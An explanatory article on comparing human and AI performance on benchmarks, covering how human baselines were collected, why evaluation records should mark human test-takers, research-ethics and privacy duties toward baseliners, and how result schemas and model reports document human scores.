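# Human-versus-model evaluation: recording who was tested and comparing people with AI systems

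## What does it mean to give a person and a model the same test?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do and to compare models with each other. Some also give the questions to people, because a score of 62% is hard to interpret without knowing whether a competent person would get 40% or 95%. Human-versus-model evaluation collects and compares both kinds of result. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, used as a reference for model scores. Most benchmarks lack one. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, 146 papers presented a human baseline and 305 did not.

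In an invented example, a web application lets anyone log in by leaving the password field empty. The task is to close this security hole without breaking anything else, and it is one item in a benchmark of a hundred coding tasks. Three contractors each try it once. A language model tries it six times, starting from a fresh copy of the code each time. Each attempt is a run, so the item has nine runs. At the end of each run, automated tests check the code and produce a score, here pass or fail. Two of the contractors' three runs pass, as do four of the model's six.

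Both results are 67%, but they measure different things. The model's figure estimates how reliably a single evaluatee (the person, AI system or human-AI team whose performance the test measures) does this item. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the usual reason for repeating runs, that a model's output varies between attempts. The contractors' figure covers three evaluatees with one run each, so it doesn't show how reliable any of them is. Asking them to repeat the task wouldn't help much, since they would remember the fix.

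Evaluators must also choose how to report the repeated runs. If the model has a two-in-three chance of passing each run, and the runs are independent, it will pass at least one of three runs about 96% of the time (1 − (1/3)³) and all three about 30% of the time ((2/3)³). Counting the item as solved when any run passes gives the model extra chances that no contractor had.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI systems on 170 software and research tasks. It used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The baseliners, the people who take a test to supply a human baseline, were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and scoring was automatic throughout. The team also used the human completion times to express a model's ability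 as a time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

The model in the example needs help that the contractors don't. A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. A scaffold is the software that lets it do these things and manages its steps. Anthropic points out that evaluating such an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, recommend testing the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable. They admit the awkward result that the same model looks more intelligent inside a better scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

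Burnell and colleagues want people to do the same tasks as models under the same conditions, with the same instructions (including any worked examples), response format and access to outside tools. The conditions can't be identical, if only because a person needs a screen to read from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes sample wording in which evaluators disclose that they moved the questions into a survey form with text boxes for their human participants. A reasonable working rule is to keep the items and scoring the same, match the conditions where possible, and record any remaining differences.

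Using the same items for people and models is the easy part. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of listening ability, is a clear example. Its 24 adult participants could not complete all of the roughly 6,000 audio items, so they took a random selection of 640. For the comparison, the researchers recalculated the models' scores on only those 640 items and averaged them in the same way.

### Taking the test and grading it

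In AI research, "human evaluation" usually means that people judge a model's output, not that they take the same test as the model. *HAL* (2026), a study of how to make chatbots more humanlike, is typical. Its 69 participants each made five comparisons, chatting with two models side by side and picking the one that felt more human. Both people and models acted as graders in *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), a project that automates the building of benchmarks for embodied AI. Ten people with relevant experience and four AI models scored the same samples of the generated material, using the same rubric.

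A grader scores the evaluatee's answers and can be a person, a program or a model. In the login example, it is a program. You can't tell who took a test from the kind of grader it uses, and one study can have people and models in both roles.

In *LabOPBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested judgment in laboratory work with open-ended questions about photographs, spectra and other evidence. Five undergraduates, five PhD participants and eight models answered the same 100 questions. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers against expert-written rubrics. The undergraduates averaged 31.0% and the PhD participants 45.9%, while the best model scored 43.7%.

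The two graders were among the eight models taking the test, so each graded its own answers, though without being told which model wrote each answer. Two human experts regraded about a fifth of one model's answers on the full benchmark, and their average for each category of question came within 1.4 percentage points of the AI graders' average. That is good agreement, but the experts regraded only a model's answers, so it is unclear whether the AI graders were as accurate on answers written by people. The comparison between the PhD participants and the best model, which scored 2.2 points apart, depends on that accuracy.

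### One record for a person, one for a model

An evaluation record is the stored data on one test attempt or result: the test-taker, the task, the conditions and the score. Formats differ, but two records from the login example might look like this.

| Field | A contractor's run | A model's run |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Login repair, version 2 | Login repair, version 2 |
| Evaluatee is human | Yes | No |
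| Evaluatee | Contractor B | Model M |
| Experience | 6 years of web development | Not applicable |
| Pay | $90 an hour | Not applicable |
| Model version | Not applicable | Release of March 3 |
| Scaffold | Not applicable | Terminal and file editor, version 1.4 |
| Token limit | Not applicable | 500,000 |
| Tools allowed | Editor and terminal, no web | Editor and terminal, no web |
| Time limit | 3 hours | 3 hours |
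| Time taken | 74 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Run | 1 of 1 | 4 of 6 |
| Grader | 12 automated tests | 12 automated tests |
| Score | Pass | Pass |

The second row, the human field, shows whether the evaluatee is a human being. It describes only the evaluatee, so if *HAL*'s results went into this format, every record would have "no" in that row, even though 69 people took part. Their involvement would appear under the grader.

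Five of the other fields apply only to people or only to AI systems. The two for people are experience and pay. Experience shows which wider group the contractor belongs to, such as working web developers, and pay is relevant to how hard the contractor tried. The three for AI systems are model version, scaffold and token limit. Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes, so a token limit caps how much text it can work through. This is roughly comparable to a time limit, but one can't be converted into the other.

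Readers also need the human field to interpret an empty entry. If the pay entry is blank in the contractor's record, information is missing and somebody should look for it. The same blank in the model's record is expected, because pay doesn't apply to a model.

*AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of how structurally novel a model's output is, shows the same split in its documentation. For the models, the researchers note the provider that ran each one and a fixed seed, the number that sets the random choices in a model's output. For the people, they note that participants were recruited through the online platform Prolific, had an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 100 earlier tasks, spoke English as a first language and gave one answer each. Three AI models did the labeling, so people were evaluated but did no grading, the reverse of *HAL*.

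### The human rows on the early leaderboards

Comparisons of this kind reached a wide audience through leaderboards, public tables that rank submitted systems by score. Three leaderboards for English language understanding, SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, listed a human score alongside the models' scores, but the way they obtained it varied a good deal.

For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a stretch of the passage. Every test question had at least three answers from crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. To produce the human score, the team graded the second answer against the others, rather than having anyone sit the finished test. Crowdworkers therefore supplied both the answers being graded and the answer key. The human score was 77.0% by exact match.

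The human score on SQuAD was 86.8% by F1, a measure that gives partial credit for shared words. F1 combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the key) and recall (the share of the key's words that are in the answer) as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Suppose the answer is "monsoon trough" and the key has "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match gives zero. Most human answers marked wrong on SQuAD differed from the key in this way and did not really disagree with it. People were also at a small disadvantage, since a model's answer could match any of the collected answers and the human answer had one fewer to match.

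*NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival dataset, used a different method to measure human performance on SQuAD and reported an F1 of 0.807. The original SQuAD figure, as cited in *NewsQA*, was 0.905 on the development set, a separate batch of questions from the test set. The best published model at the time scored 0.778, about 3 points below the new human figure and nearly 13 below the original.

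In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on GLUE, a suite of nine tasks from 2018. They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then had them label up to 500 test items for each task. Five workers labeled each item, and the majority label was used as the human answer. The human average was 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best model as of May 24, 2019.

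Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative, and the results on one task show why. Models beat crowdworkers by more than 12 F1 points at judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The people and models answered comparable items, but the models had trained on 364,000 labeled pairs and the people had seen 20. When the researchers retrained BERT on only 500 pairs, its F1 fell from 72.1 to 51.2, below the crowdworkers' 59.5.

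The human lead lasted about six weeks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported in *SuperGLUE* that a model had reached 88.4 by early July. The paper introduced a harder suite of eight tasks, on which they estimated human performance at 89.8 and their own strongest model scored 71.5. They expected the gaps to be hard to close. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) already listed Microsoft's DeBERTa in first place with 90.3, but cautioned that a higher average did not mean a win on every task.

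DeBERTa's half-point lead over people on SuperGLUE was less secure than it looked. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* ("NLU" is natural language understanding), Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) traced where the human scores had come from. On two of the eight tasks, the human score was based on four people. These tasks were WiC, where the test-taker decides whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and MultiRC, a reading test. Each task counts for an eighth of the overall score, so four more points for people on any single task would have eliminated DeBERTa's lead.

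On most tasks, people and models did not answer the same set of items. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human score came from 100 of the 3,245 test items. Tedeschi and colleagues list MultiRC as one of three tasks that people took in full, but according to a note in the SuperGLUE paper, the human score for MultiRC came from only part of its test set. Where pay was disclosed, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour.

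By the time Tedeschi and colleagues wrote their review, the human baseline ranked 8th on SuperGLUE, 23rd on GLUE and 30th on SQuAD2.0, a later version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. They concluded that these rankings were no real evidence that the models of the day had superhuman ability. They added that no one had the evidence to claim that people were still better, either.

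## Why should a result say whether a human or a model was tested?

Suppose an analyst exports a benchmark's evaluation records to a spreadsheet and loses the field that marks human runs. Every score is still correct, but later calculations may go wrong, because many of them use human runs and model runs for different purposes.

The time-horizon study by Kwa and colleagues uses human runs to measure how long a task takes people and model runs to measure how often a model succeeds at it. The team set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful human times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. They preferred it to the ordinary mean because a few slow runs skew human times upward, and because it predicted model performance better.

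If three people finish a task in 60, 90 and 135 minutes, the geometric mean of their times is 90 minutes (the cube root of 60 × 90 × 135). If the calculation mistakenly includes three successful model runs of 6 minutes each, the mean of all six times is about 23 minutes. The task then looks nearly four times easier, although no person did it any faster. A model that succeeds at half of such tasks would get a time horizon of 23 minutes instead of 90. The error grows as models get faster. If the three model runs took 1 minute each, the mean would be about 9 minutes.

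Pooling human and model results distorts success rates in the same way. If a model passes two of its eight runs and all three people pass, the pooled rate is 45%, while the model's rate is 25%.

Speed doesn't reliably distinguish model runs from human ones, because some people are very fast too. Kwa and colleagues timed people on software issues from their own organization's code. One issue took a contractor 81 minutes, but someone who maintained that code took 5 minutes.

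### Twenty runs are not always twenty participants

If a file has 40 runs of one item, 20 by different people and 20 by a single model, someone could easily report a study of 40 participants without the human field. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on language models in psychology research, explains that a model's runs share the same parameters and training history, so counting them as separate participants inflates the sample and makes the result look more precise than it is.

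A list of names would show that the same test-taker appears 20 times, but not whether that test-taker could remember the earlier attempts, as a person would.

The difference between several people and one model run several times also affects majority votes, which Nangia and Bowman used for their human score on GLUE. If five people each have a 70% chance of getting a yes-or-no item right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If a model repeats its mistakes, the majority of five runs is no more accurate than a single run. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites a study in which models failed to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds" for this reason.

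Unlabeled records can also lead researchers to recruit too few people for a later study. Researchers often decide how many baseliners they need by looking at how widely scores varied in earlier data, and model answers tend to vary less than human ones. Lin describes work by Bisbee and colleagues (2024) in which a standard formula, applied to model-generated figures, gave a sample size that was only a fraction of the number of people needed.

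### Why a run failed

People sometimes fail tasks for reasons that have little to do with the task. Some contractors in the time-horizon study gave up for unclear reasons, and Kwa and colleagues suspect boredom or interruptions. The pay scheme made this worse, because a contractor who expected to struggle could earn more by guessing quickly and moving on. The team left failed human runs out of its length ratings, partly for this reason.

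Models can also fail for irrelevant reasons, as in a few runs in the same study that failed because of faults in the team's infrastructure. It makes sense to fix such faults and repeat the runs. But a model giving up by itself is a real result. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that the model had abandoned the task prematurely in 16 of them. So a record that reads "stopped after four minutes, no answer" might be noise if a contractor was tested and a fair failure if o1 was.

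Refusals cause a similar problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites refusal rates of nearly 30% when major models answer standard psychological questionnaires written for people. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 exam questions and gets 50 of the other 70 right. An analyst who assumes that a person skipped the 30 blank questions, and drops them, will report 71%. Counting refusals as wrong gives 50%. Either figure can be defensible, depending on whether the analyst wants to measure what the model knows or what a user would get from it, but the analyst has to know that the blanks are refusals. Similarly, a rule meant to catch careless people by discarding implausibly fast answers could throw out nearly every model run.

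### Time and cost

Kwa and colleagues report human effort in hours of work. For the AI systems, they report about 50,000 hours of ordinary processor time and 2,000 hours on H100s (a type of Nvidia data-center chip) to run the task environments, plus the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100-hours to run the models. All of these figures are in hours, but adding them together would give a meaningless total because the human hours are working time and the rest are machine time.

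A person's hourly rate can't be used to price a model's work either. In the login example, the contractor's 74 minutes at $90 an hour cost $111. At the same rate, the model's 6 minutes would cost $9, but providers usually charge by the token. If the run used 400,000 tokens at $5 per million, it cost $2.

Even that may leave out the time people often spend checking the model's work. In the test on internal software issues, maintainers spent an average of 3.5 minutes reviewing each submission, and they could fix the easiest issues themselves in 5 minutes. Handing those issues to a model would save them very little time, even if the model were free and always right.

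### What evaluators owe the people they test

Leaving out the human field can also harm the people tested. Evaluators often publish complete logs of model runs so that others can check them. If unmarked human runs are in the same folder, the release may include a person's wrong answers, pay and voice. Kwa and colleagues' contractors, for example, had their screens and audio recorded to prevent cheating.

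The Common Rule is the main US regulation for research on people. It applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and to institutions that have agreed to follow it, so a company that uses its own money to test contractors may fall outside it. An institutional review board (IRB) generally reviews research under the rule, checking risks, consent and privacy. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), defines a human subject as a living individual *about* whom a researcher obtains information.

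Whether a worker counts as a human subject depends largely on whether researchers collect information about the worker or merely from them. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) draw this distinction in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. Somebody who labels photographs to train a model supplies information about photographs, and in their view is doing the research team's work. If the researchers analyze how well that person performs, the information is about the person. On this reasoning, somebody tested to provide a human baseline is normally a human subject, and somebody who only writes the answer key normally isn't. SQuAD's crowdworkers provided both the baseline and the answer key.

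IRBs disagree about when crowdworkers count as human subjects, and researchers have often not addressed the question. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 papers that used crowdworkers, published at the top language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020. Only 14 mentioned IRB review or an exemption from it.

Many human baselines probably qualify for an exemption. The Common Rule has one for research that involves only cognitive, aptitude or achievement tests and similar procedures, provided that it meets at least one of three conditions:

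- The records don't allow anyone to identify the participants readily.
- Disclosure of the answers would not reasonably expose participants to legal liability or damage their finances, employability, education or reputation.
- The participants are identifiable, but an IRB has reviewed the privacy protections.

According to Kaushik and colleagues, an IRB has to certify the exemption, so researchers can't grant it to themselves. The condition about employability matters a lot for professional baseliners, because a security engineer who failed an easy login repair wouldn't want a future employer to find the result.

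Researchers' more familiar duties to human participants concern consent and pay. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) advises researchers to get consent before collecting data, explain how they will use it, and consider wages both where participants live and where the research takes place when setting pay. It also suggests following IRB practice where no IRB has authority. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks researchers to pay at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country. The lowest pay that Tedeschi and colleagues found for the work behind the SuperGLUE human scores was about half the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour. Disclosure of ethics approval and consent can be brief. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of people and AI systems in cyber defense, states in one sentence that the Rutgers University IRB approved the work as minimal-risk research and that all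 participants gave informed consent.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) that a candidate's written answers in a professional exam and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. This holds even if the candidate is identified by a number instead of a name. The court recognized that candidates have an interest in being able to object to their answers being published without permission, and a right to see their answers but not to correct wrong ones. The exam questions are not the candidate's personal data. A benchmark differs from a professional exam in that no one's career is supposed to depend on it, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a baseliner's answers are personal data. But the court reasoned partly that answers reflect a person's knowledge and judgment, and a baseliner's answers do too.

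Replacing names with codes helps, within limits. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the same court held that coded data need not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people. But the organization that collected the data has a duty, from the moment of collection, to tell people who will receive their data, whether or not the recipient can identify them. The case arose under the rules for the EU's own institutions, which closely resemble the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that applies to everyone else. In October 2026 the member states agreed that a revised GDPR should keep its definition of personal data and add standards for coding, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but negotiations on the final text were still to come.

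Evaluators who want to publish run-level data are safest deciding to do so before the first session. The consent form should say that individual results will be public and in what form. The public file can then give a code, a broad band of experience, the time and the score, while recordings and the list linking codes to names stay private. Broad bands are worth the lost detail because "6 years of web development, $90 an hour" may identify one person in a pool of twenty.

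Free-text answers need extra care. Kaushik and colleagues describe a project that used published, anonymized datasets to train models to predict which crowdworker had written a given text. They also see a loophole in which one team collects and releases coded data without analyzing the workers, a second team analyzes the workers without meeting them, and possibly neither needs an IRB. They propose changing the Common Rule to treat releasing such data the same way as analyzing it.

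### What a yes or no leaves out

A "yes" in the human field covers people with very different abilities. On *LabOPBench*, the best model scored above the undergraduates and below the PhD participants. Both groups would have "yes" in their records, so a reader who saw only that entry couldn't tell whether the model did better or worse than people.

Familiarity with the task can matter even more than training. On the internal software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. The models' success rates were about what we would predict from the contractors' times, and lower than we would predict from the maintainers' times. This comparison covers only a handful of issues, but the gap between the two groups is large.

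The entry also doesn't record whether the evaluatee could use tools. In the time-horizon study, human participants could use AI tools on the seven longest machine-learning tasks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. These gaps are good reasons to record more about the evaluatee, but the field should stay because readers need it to interpret the other entries.

### Could one test suit any kind of mind?

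A more fundamental objection is that the distinction itself is out of date. José Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and colleagues developed universal psychometrics, which aims to measure the cognitive abilities of any system, biological, artificial or mixed. Its most ambitious idea is a universal test that would work for a person, an animal, a machine or a group of them, and so couldn't depend on reading English or holding a pencil. *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of the field, argues that the division into animals, humans and machines is "no longer useful" for evaluating cognitive abilities.

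The argument has some force, because if learning ability is one thing, it is odd to measure it with one instrument in people and another in machines. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) points out that psychologists use different tests for the same ability depending on the subject, and questions whether that is reasonable. The theory also anticipated the practical problem that a person working with an AI system doesn't fit neatly under "yes" or "no". *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (2013) gives the spread of bots, hybrids and collectives online as one of its motivations.

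But the same test can measure different things in different test-takers. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in everyone, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between people and models are invalid without it. In a simple version, the score on a question is *a* + *b* × (the trait) + random error, where *a* is the expected score when the trait is zero and *b* is how much the score changes per unit of the trait. If *a* and *b* are the same for people and models, equal scores are evidence of equal levels of the trait.

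A result should say whether a human or a model was tested because the same score often means different things for each. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* describes earlier work in which three models taking a personality questionnaire tended to agree with statements regardless of content, even opposite ones, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale. If a model agrees one point too readily, it will score 4 where a person with the same trait level scores 3, and they will seem to differ in personality.

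A small change to a reasoning test can affect a model much more than a person. Lin cites a case in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, went from 97.5% to 0% on a puzzle about false beliefs when the object in the story was placed on a box instead of in it. People who understood the first version would be unlikely to all fail the second. Whether a result holds up under such changes matters less when the claim is only about the outcome. For example, if a login page no longer accepts an empty password after a repair, the repair worked, whether a person or a model made it.

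To check for invariance, researchers estimate *a* and *b* separately from human answers and from model answers, then compare the estimates. They can't do that unless the records show which answers came from humans. Even a universal test would therefore need the human field, at least until somebody had shown that it was universal. Critics can fairly object that a field with only two values doesn't cover hybrids, but evaluators can fix this by adding an entry for any AI system that the person used.

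## What do evaluation records and reports say about the people tested?

The human field is useful only if the formats evaluators use to store results have room for it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared schema, which specifies the fields in a record and what may go in them, and a public database of results in that format. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results from leaderboards, papers and evaluation software. The schema has no human field, although contributors have used it to record human results.

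### A person in the model's place

Every record in this format must have seven top-level fields. Five give the schema version, an identifier, the record's creation time, the source of the result and the software that ran the evaluation. The other two are `evaluation_results`, which holds the scores, and `model_info`, which describes the model and must include its name. Each record covers one evaluation run of one model. The schema doesn't allow top-level fields that it doesn't list, so contributors can't add, for example, one for a human participant.

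They can, however, enter "Human" as the name of a model. Batzner and colleagues list the 25 models with the most runs in the database, and "Human" ranks 13th with 545 runs, between GPT-4V (559) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (475). Anyone who averages the scores of all the listed models on a benchmark without checking their names may therefore include human scores.

The real number of human runs could be higher than 545, because contributors spell names differently. "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" have separate entries in the same list, with 610 and 604 runs. If some contributors wrote "Human expert" or "Human (average)", the human count may not include those runs. The two Claude entries could simply be merged, but merging all the human entries would combine different groups, such as experts and crowdworkers.

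The contractor's run from the login example shows how much of a human result the format can hold.

| Contractor's record | Place in an Every Eval Ever record |
|---|---|
| Login repair, version 2 | Name of the evaluation |
| Evaluatee is human: yes | None, apart from "Human" as the model's name |
| Contractor B | Model name or identifier in `model_info` |
| 6 years of experience, $90 an hour | Free text in `additional_details` |
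| Editor and terminal, no web | `generation_config`, the settings for producing the model's output |
| Time limit of 3 hours | `generation_config` |
| Time taken: 74 minutes | Generation time, in an optional file of item-level results |
| 12 automated tests | Description of the metric |
| Pass | `score_details` |

Most of the information about the people tested fits in the record if they are described as models. For example, a contractor who spent 74 minutes on a task would be entered as a model that took 74 minutes to generate its output. Contributors can make up their own labels in `additional_details`, so software can't reliably find or compare the entries. One contributor might write "experience: 6 years" and another "seniority: mid-level".

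Group results are harder to store than a single contractor's run. A human baseline is usually an average over several people, but a record for the average of fifteen experts looks the same as a record for one expert. The schema allows a sample count beside the uncertainty of a score. This count would normally be the number of items for a model, but for a human baseline it could be the number of items or people, and a reader couldn't tell which.

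Version 0.2.0 of the schema has one field meant for a human score, `expert_baseline`. It takes a single number and belongs to the settings for AI graders, which also require the grading model's name and prompt. A benchmark that scores answers by exact match has no AI grader, so contributors must record its human score elsewhere.

A record in this schema is still better than a leaderboard row called "human", which may give only a label and a score. The record also shows where the score came from, when somebody collected it and whether higher is better. Such context can explain large discrepancies. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, which differed because of the evaluation software. Two human scores on one test can differ as much because of who took it or how long they had, but the schema has no dedicated fields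 for the people.

The EvalEval Coalition, the group of researchers behind the database, reviewed the schema in July 2026. Its *Review summary* counts 79 open comments, and none of those it sets out mentions human test-takers. Under `model_info`, a reviewer asks how to record a system that passes work between several models, and another replies that support is planned. One reviewer complains that an average over a suite of benchmarks looks just like a result on a single benchmark, so the reviewer's software has to guess which is which. Software that reads the database similarly has to guess from the name whether a result is human.

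### A checklist with no matching field

The same coalition runs a website that displays these results with background on the benchmarks and models. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *EVALUATION CARDS*. They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and condensed them into a checklist. For evaluators who use human performance as a reference, the checklist covers which people they tested, under which conditions, how they made the comparison fair and what limitations remain. It also has items on ethics approval, consent and pay.

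The website has few dedicated fields for this information. Benchmark descriptions have a free-text field for baseline results, where a human score may appear among model scores. They also have fields for consent procedures and compliance, including IRB approval. Individual results come from Every Eval Ever, where human results have "Human" in place of a model.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately included only checklist items that evaluators are likely to have published already because, they argue, documentation schemes that make people fill in new forms have historically had little uptake. That is a sensible reason, but evaluators rarely publish details about the people they tested, so the website has no fields for those details, and evaluators then have one less reason to publish them.

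The website's automatic warnings are also written for models. A result gets a reproducibility warning if it lacks the maximum output length or the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The EvalEval Coalition explains in its guide for researchers that a blank means "not reported". The temperature setting doesn't apply to people, but a human result that went through the same checks would get a warning for lacking it. In the plain-language view, the warning reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A missing time limit can trigger a warning only on benchmarks for AI agents, and omitting the number of people tested never triggers one.

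Nearly all results get this warning, so it doesn't single out human ones. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lack at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test. Models are poorly documented too, but they at least have fields that show what is missing.

### What a model report should contain

AI developers often publish a model report, also called a system card, describing the safety tests they ran on a new model. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* specifies what these reports should include about chemical and biological benchmarks. In their own safety policies, developers commit to testing for dangerous capabilities, and such tests are also a key component of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

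Human baselines matter in this area because many people treat expert-level performance as the point at which a model becomes worrying. If the experts in the baseline were rushed or bored, their score will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. The standard therefore has three criteria for reports with a human baseline and two for reports without one. Each criterion has a minimum level and a stricter level for full credit.

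| Subject | Minimum | Further details for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How evaluators recruited them, and any likely source of bias |
| Scores | Suitable summary statistics, such as the mean | Uncertainty, reasons for choosing those statistics, and important differences from the model's test |
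| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How evaluators motivated people, the time they spent on a typical question, and any problems |
| Reason for having no baseline | Brief justification | Supporting details, such as a rough estimate of the cost |
| Substitute for a baseline | Another way to interpret the model's score | Why the comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The standard comes with sample passages from invented reports. In one, 15 experts with PhDs average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Thirteen of them work in the US. They have eight hours, can use the internet but not AI assistants, and earn $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. They take 7.5 minutes per question on average, and 14 of the 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

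A model that scored 68% would be above the experts' average of 62% but inside the interval, so its score wouldn't establish that it had overtaken experts. The pay and effort ratings make it less likely that the experts didn't try. Because they had no AI assistants, their score reflects what they can do without that help, which may differ from what they do at work.

The developer must include all this in the model report even if somebody else collected the baseline and already described it elsewhere. This rule matters because many developers run benchmarks that come with a human score, and it is easy to copy the score without its description.

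According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, most valid reasons for omitting a human baseline are likely to be of two kinds. The first is that testing people is infeasible because of cost, law or safety. In one sample passage, US export controls cover the knowledge being tested, so the developer could recruit only "US persons" and would have to wait 6 to 12 months for approval. The second is that a human score would be uninformative, because the tasks are trivial for people or because weaker models have already far outperformed experts.

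The developer must then offer some other way to interpret the result. In one sample report, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and anything higher would be highly concerning. The developer of a less capable model can instead show that it scores below a leading one. The standard warns that, as leading models improve, new models can keep scoring below them even as their own ability rises to a worrying level.

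The standard covers how well a developer reports an evaluation, not how well it ran the evaluation. A developer could use three unmotivated students as its human baseline and still earn full credit, as long as it described them honestly. This is reasonable, since readers who know about the three students can ignore the comparison.

A more practical limitation is that the criteria ask for prose summaries rather than individual scores. If a question's answer key later turns out to be wrong, readers can't remove that question and recalculate the human average. Publishing individual scores would solve this but raise the consent and privacy problems discussed earlier, which are especially serious for experts in dangerous pathogens.

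### Three model reports from spring 2025

Developers had room for improvement before the standard came out. The standard has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied these criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they chose partly because the reports were among the most detailed at the time.

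All three researchers had also worked on the standard. To limit the effect of personal judgment, two of them usually rated each evaluation separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. Only one did the initial rating for the Gemini report. The researchers also sent their ratings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections.

No report came close to meeting every criterion. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best-documented evaluation in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The Gemini report was the only one of the three with labeled confidence intervals for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work, but the only one without human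 scores for that test.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, so readers could see that it was better than its predecessors but not whether it was better than a scientist. Reed and colleagues added expert scores that had already been published for the same tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The missing expert comparison is a serious omission in a report about misuse risk.

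The added scores also made for an uneven comparison on the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts had to select every correct answer and Gemini only had to pick one. Picking one was easier for OpenAI's models. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59% in that format, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when they had to select every correct answer. Slight changes to the set of questions may explain part of these drops. Still, if the easier format would have helped the experts even half as much, Gemini's advantage on this test would shrink considerably or disappear. A human score is hard to reuse without a record of the exact version of the test that people took.

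Three reports are a small sample, and all were published before the standard. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time. The results are therefore best read as describing good practice in early 2025, not what developers do now.

### How often do benchmarks describe their human baselines?

These human scores often come from the papers that introduce benchmarks, but many of those papers don't include one. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The researchers used keywords and then an AI model to narrow 46,114 papers down to 522, which 29 experts checked by hand. That left 445 papers, each of which introduced or substantially changed a benchmark.

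The experts answered a fixed set of questions about every paper, including whether it presented a human baseline. The 146 yeses and 305 noes given earlier add up to 451, not 445, but the share with a baseline is about a third whichever total is used.

Two reviewers independently read a random sample of the papers and disagreed on the human baseline question about one time in five. The researchers corrected the agreement rate for chance using the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which for a yes-or-no question is 2 × (share of agreement) − 1. Agreement of 80.5% therefore gives 0.61, where 0 is the level expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. The average across all their questions was lower, at 0.52.

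Reviewers probably disagree partly because people play several roles in building a benchmark. SQuAD's human score, for example, came from the same crowdworkers who supplied its answer key. One reviewer might call that a baseline and another a check on the quality of the answers. If experts reading a paper can't agree on whether people took the test, software that collects results from thousands of papers will probably make mistakes too.

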